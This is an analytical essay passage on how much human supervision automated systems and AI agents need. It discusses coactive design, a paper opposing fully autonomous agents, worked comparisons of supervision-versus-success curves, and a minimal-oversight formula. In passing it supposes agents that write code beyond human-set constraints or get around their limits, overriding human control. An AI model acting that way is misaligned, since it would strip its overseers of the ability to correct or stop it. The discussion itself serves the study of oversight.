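The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats automation and human control as two separate scales and argues that a good design can be high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the picture and can override either setting.

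This is persuasive for tools that one person uses at a time, but harder to apply to a fleet. Herrmann points out that people living with many automated processes at once, as in a smart home, will lack the capacity and time to control each in detail. They could have complete control in principle but hardly ever use it.

Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed coactive design, an approach that starts from how people and robots depend on each other. Designers using it ask what each side needs to see, predict and direct to work with the other. In the warehouse, this might lead to a picking robot that shows when it can't distinguish between holding one bottle and holding two. A person could check in two seconds. The robot would receive more help than one without this display and make fewer mistakes. Making a robot more independent without such a display could make it harder to help when it fails.

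The strongest opposition to removing people comes from Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. At the lowest level of their autonomy scale, the AI model has no influence on what the program does next. At the second-highest level, the agent chooses which tools to use and when, but people decide which tools exist. At the highest level, a "fully autonomous" agent can write and run its own code beyond constraints that people set in advance, which could let it override human control.

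This definition is about what an agent may do, not how much help it gets. A welding robot that runs the same program unattended all night isn't fully autonomous in this sense, and presumably neither is a driverless taxi. A coding agent that can get around its limits might be, even with an engineer watching. The paper therefore opposes one kind of permission but doesn't show that every reduction in supervision is dangerous.

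The claim that risk grows with autonomy also has exceptions. It is based on a review of products and earlier research, not on measured rates of harm. As the paper says, errors can build up over many unsupervised steps, but people make errors too. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same kinds of street, even though their passengers have no control over the driving. The case against fully autonomous agents is strongest where a mistake could leave people unable to correct it, because a good average record would not make up for such a mistake.

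A more moderate proposal is to give a system more autonomy as it proves reliable. A company starts by approving every important action, then gradually limits the requirement to actions that are risky or hard to reverse. This is sensible, but the evidence of reliability has to come from work the system does without human help. If an agent has a clean record because an engineer fixed its mistakes, the record doesn't show that the agent needs less supervision.

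Justifying much autonomy also takes many trials, as the zero-failure rule shows. A record on small refunds is weak evidence about large ones, and a major software update may make part of the record obsolete. The company must therefore be willing to withdraw permission as well as grant it.

### Two systems whose curves cross

A single supervision figure can't show which system to buy, because systems differ in how much they gain from help. Suppose two systems do the same work:

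| Help per hour | System A succeeds | System B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95% |
| 10 minutes | 99% | 97% |

B fails less often than A without help, but more often when each gets ten minutes of help. Help removes nine-tenths of A's failures but only two-fifths of B's, perhaps because A requests help on the tasks it is likely to get wrong. A buyer who wanted as little supervision as possible would choose B with no help and accept five times as many failures as A has with help.

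If each success rate rises in a straight line, A gains 0.9 percentage points per minute of help and B gains 0.2. The lines cross where

90 + 0.9*m* = 95 + 0.2*m*

which gives *m* = 7.1 minutes, when both succeed 96.4% of the time. B is better with less help than that, and A is better with more.

One way to choose between systems is to set a standard for the work and compare how much supervision each system needs to meet it.

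| Required success rate | Help A needs per hour | Help B needs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.6 minutes | None |
| 96% | 6.7 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 97% | 7.8 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | More than 10 minutes, if it can get there at all |

We can't tell which system needs less supervision until somebody sets the standard the systems must meet. Setting the standard first suits a regulator, who usually cares more about the result than about the staffing.

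A hospital with a fixed number of staff may prefer to set the amount of supervision and compare the risk. With five minutes of supervision an hour, system A fails in 5.5% of tasks and system B in 4%. With ten minutes, A fails in 1% and B in 3%. This method can mislead, because one system will have the lower failure rate even if neither is acceptable with that much supervision.

A buyer who can put a price on failures can compare them directly with the cost of supervision. Suppose each system does 60 tasks an hour and a supervisor costs $30 an hour, so ten minutes of help costs $5. A with that help has 0.6 failures an hour, and B without help has 3. Choosing A avoids 2.4 failures an hour, so the help is worth buying if each failure costs more than about $2.08. A wrong item in a customer's box probably costs more than that, and a wrong medicine certainly does.

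Real curves are unlikely to be straight. If A asks first about the tasks it is most likely to fail, the first two minutes might raise its success rate to 96%, and the curves would cross much earlier. A curve can also fall if extra supervision leads people to interrupt good runs. So developers would have to measure performance at several levels of help, on the same tasks and with similar supervisors. Testing only with no help and with unlimited help would miss the levels most companies use.

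### The minimal oversight model

Azevedo tries to calculate how much review a system needs, using the formula for masking. If people review only a share *r* of the work, the success rate after correction is *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c* × *r*. Setting this equal to a target *T* and solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*T* − *s*)/((1 − *s*) × *c*)

Suppose the system succeeds in 55% of tasks, reviewers catch 65% of the failures they look at, and the target is 80%. People then have to review 0.25/0.2925, or about 85%, of the work. A target of 90% would require them to review 120% of the work, which is impossible, and reviewing everything would achieve only 84%. Under this model, people should not give the system a task with a 90% target until either the system or the reviewers improve.

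The model also estimates how long a system can run before people need to intervene. In one example, based on a reconstructed software project, the best quality the system can reach is 86% and the target is 75%. Subtracting 4.6 percentage points for the complexity of the workflow from this 11-point gap leaves a buffer of 6.4 points. If quality drifts down by 1.2 points per period, the buffer lasts about 5.3 periods. In simulations, the formula correctly predicted that halving the drift doubles the time before intervention, but it overestimated the times by about 20%.

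These calculations are useful mainly because they start from a required result rather than a wish for less supervision. But Azevedo tested the model almost entirely on simulated data generated from the model's own assumptions. The model treats every outcome as either right or wrong, assumes that different parts of the system fail independently, and keeps the reviewers' catch rate fixed. The last assumption is doubtful because people tend to catch a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer. A company that relied on it might schedule too little review for a machine that had recently improved.

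The model also leaves out good work that reviewers spoil. It would predict that the picking robot and its supervisor get 99% of boxes right, but the actual figure was 97.1%. The omission matters most when the machine already performs well. Suppose a robot succeeds in 97% of tasks, its reviewer catches 65% of the failures, and the target is 98%. The model predicts that reviewing about half of the work is enough. But if the reviewer also spoils 2% of the good work she reviews, she causes almost as many failures as she prevents, and the success rate stays at about 97% however much she reviews. To reach the target, the company would have to improve the robot or the reviewer's judgement.
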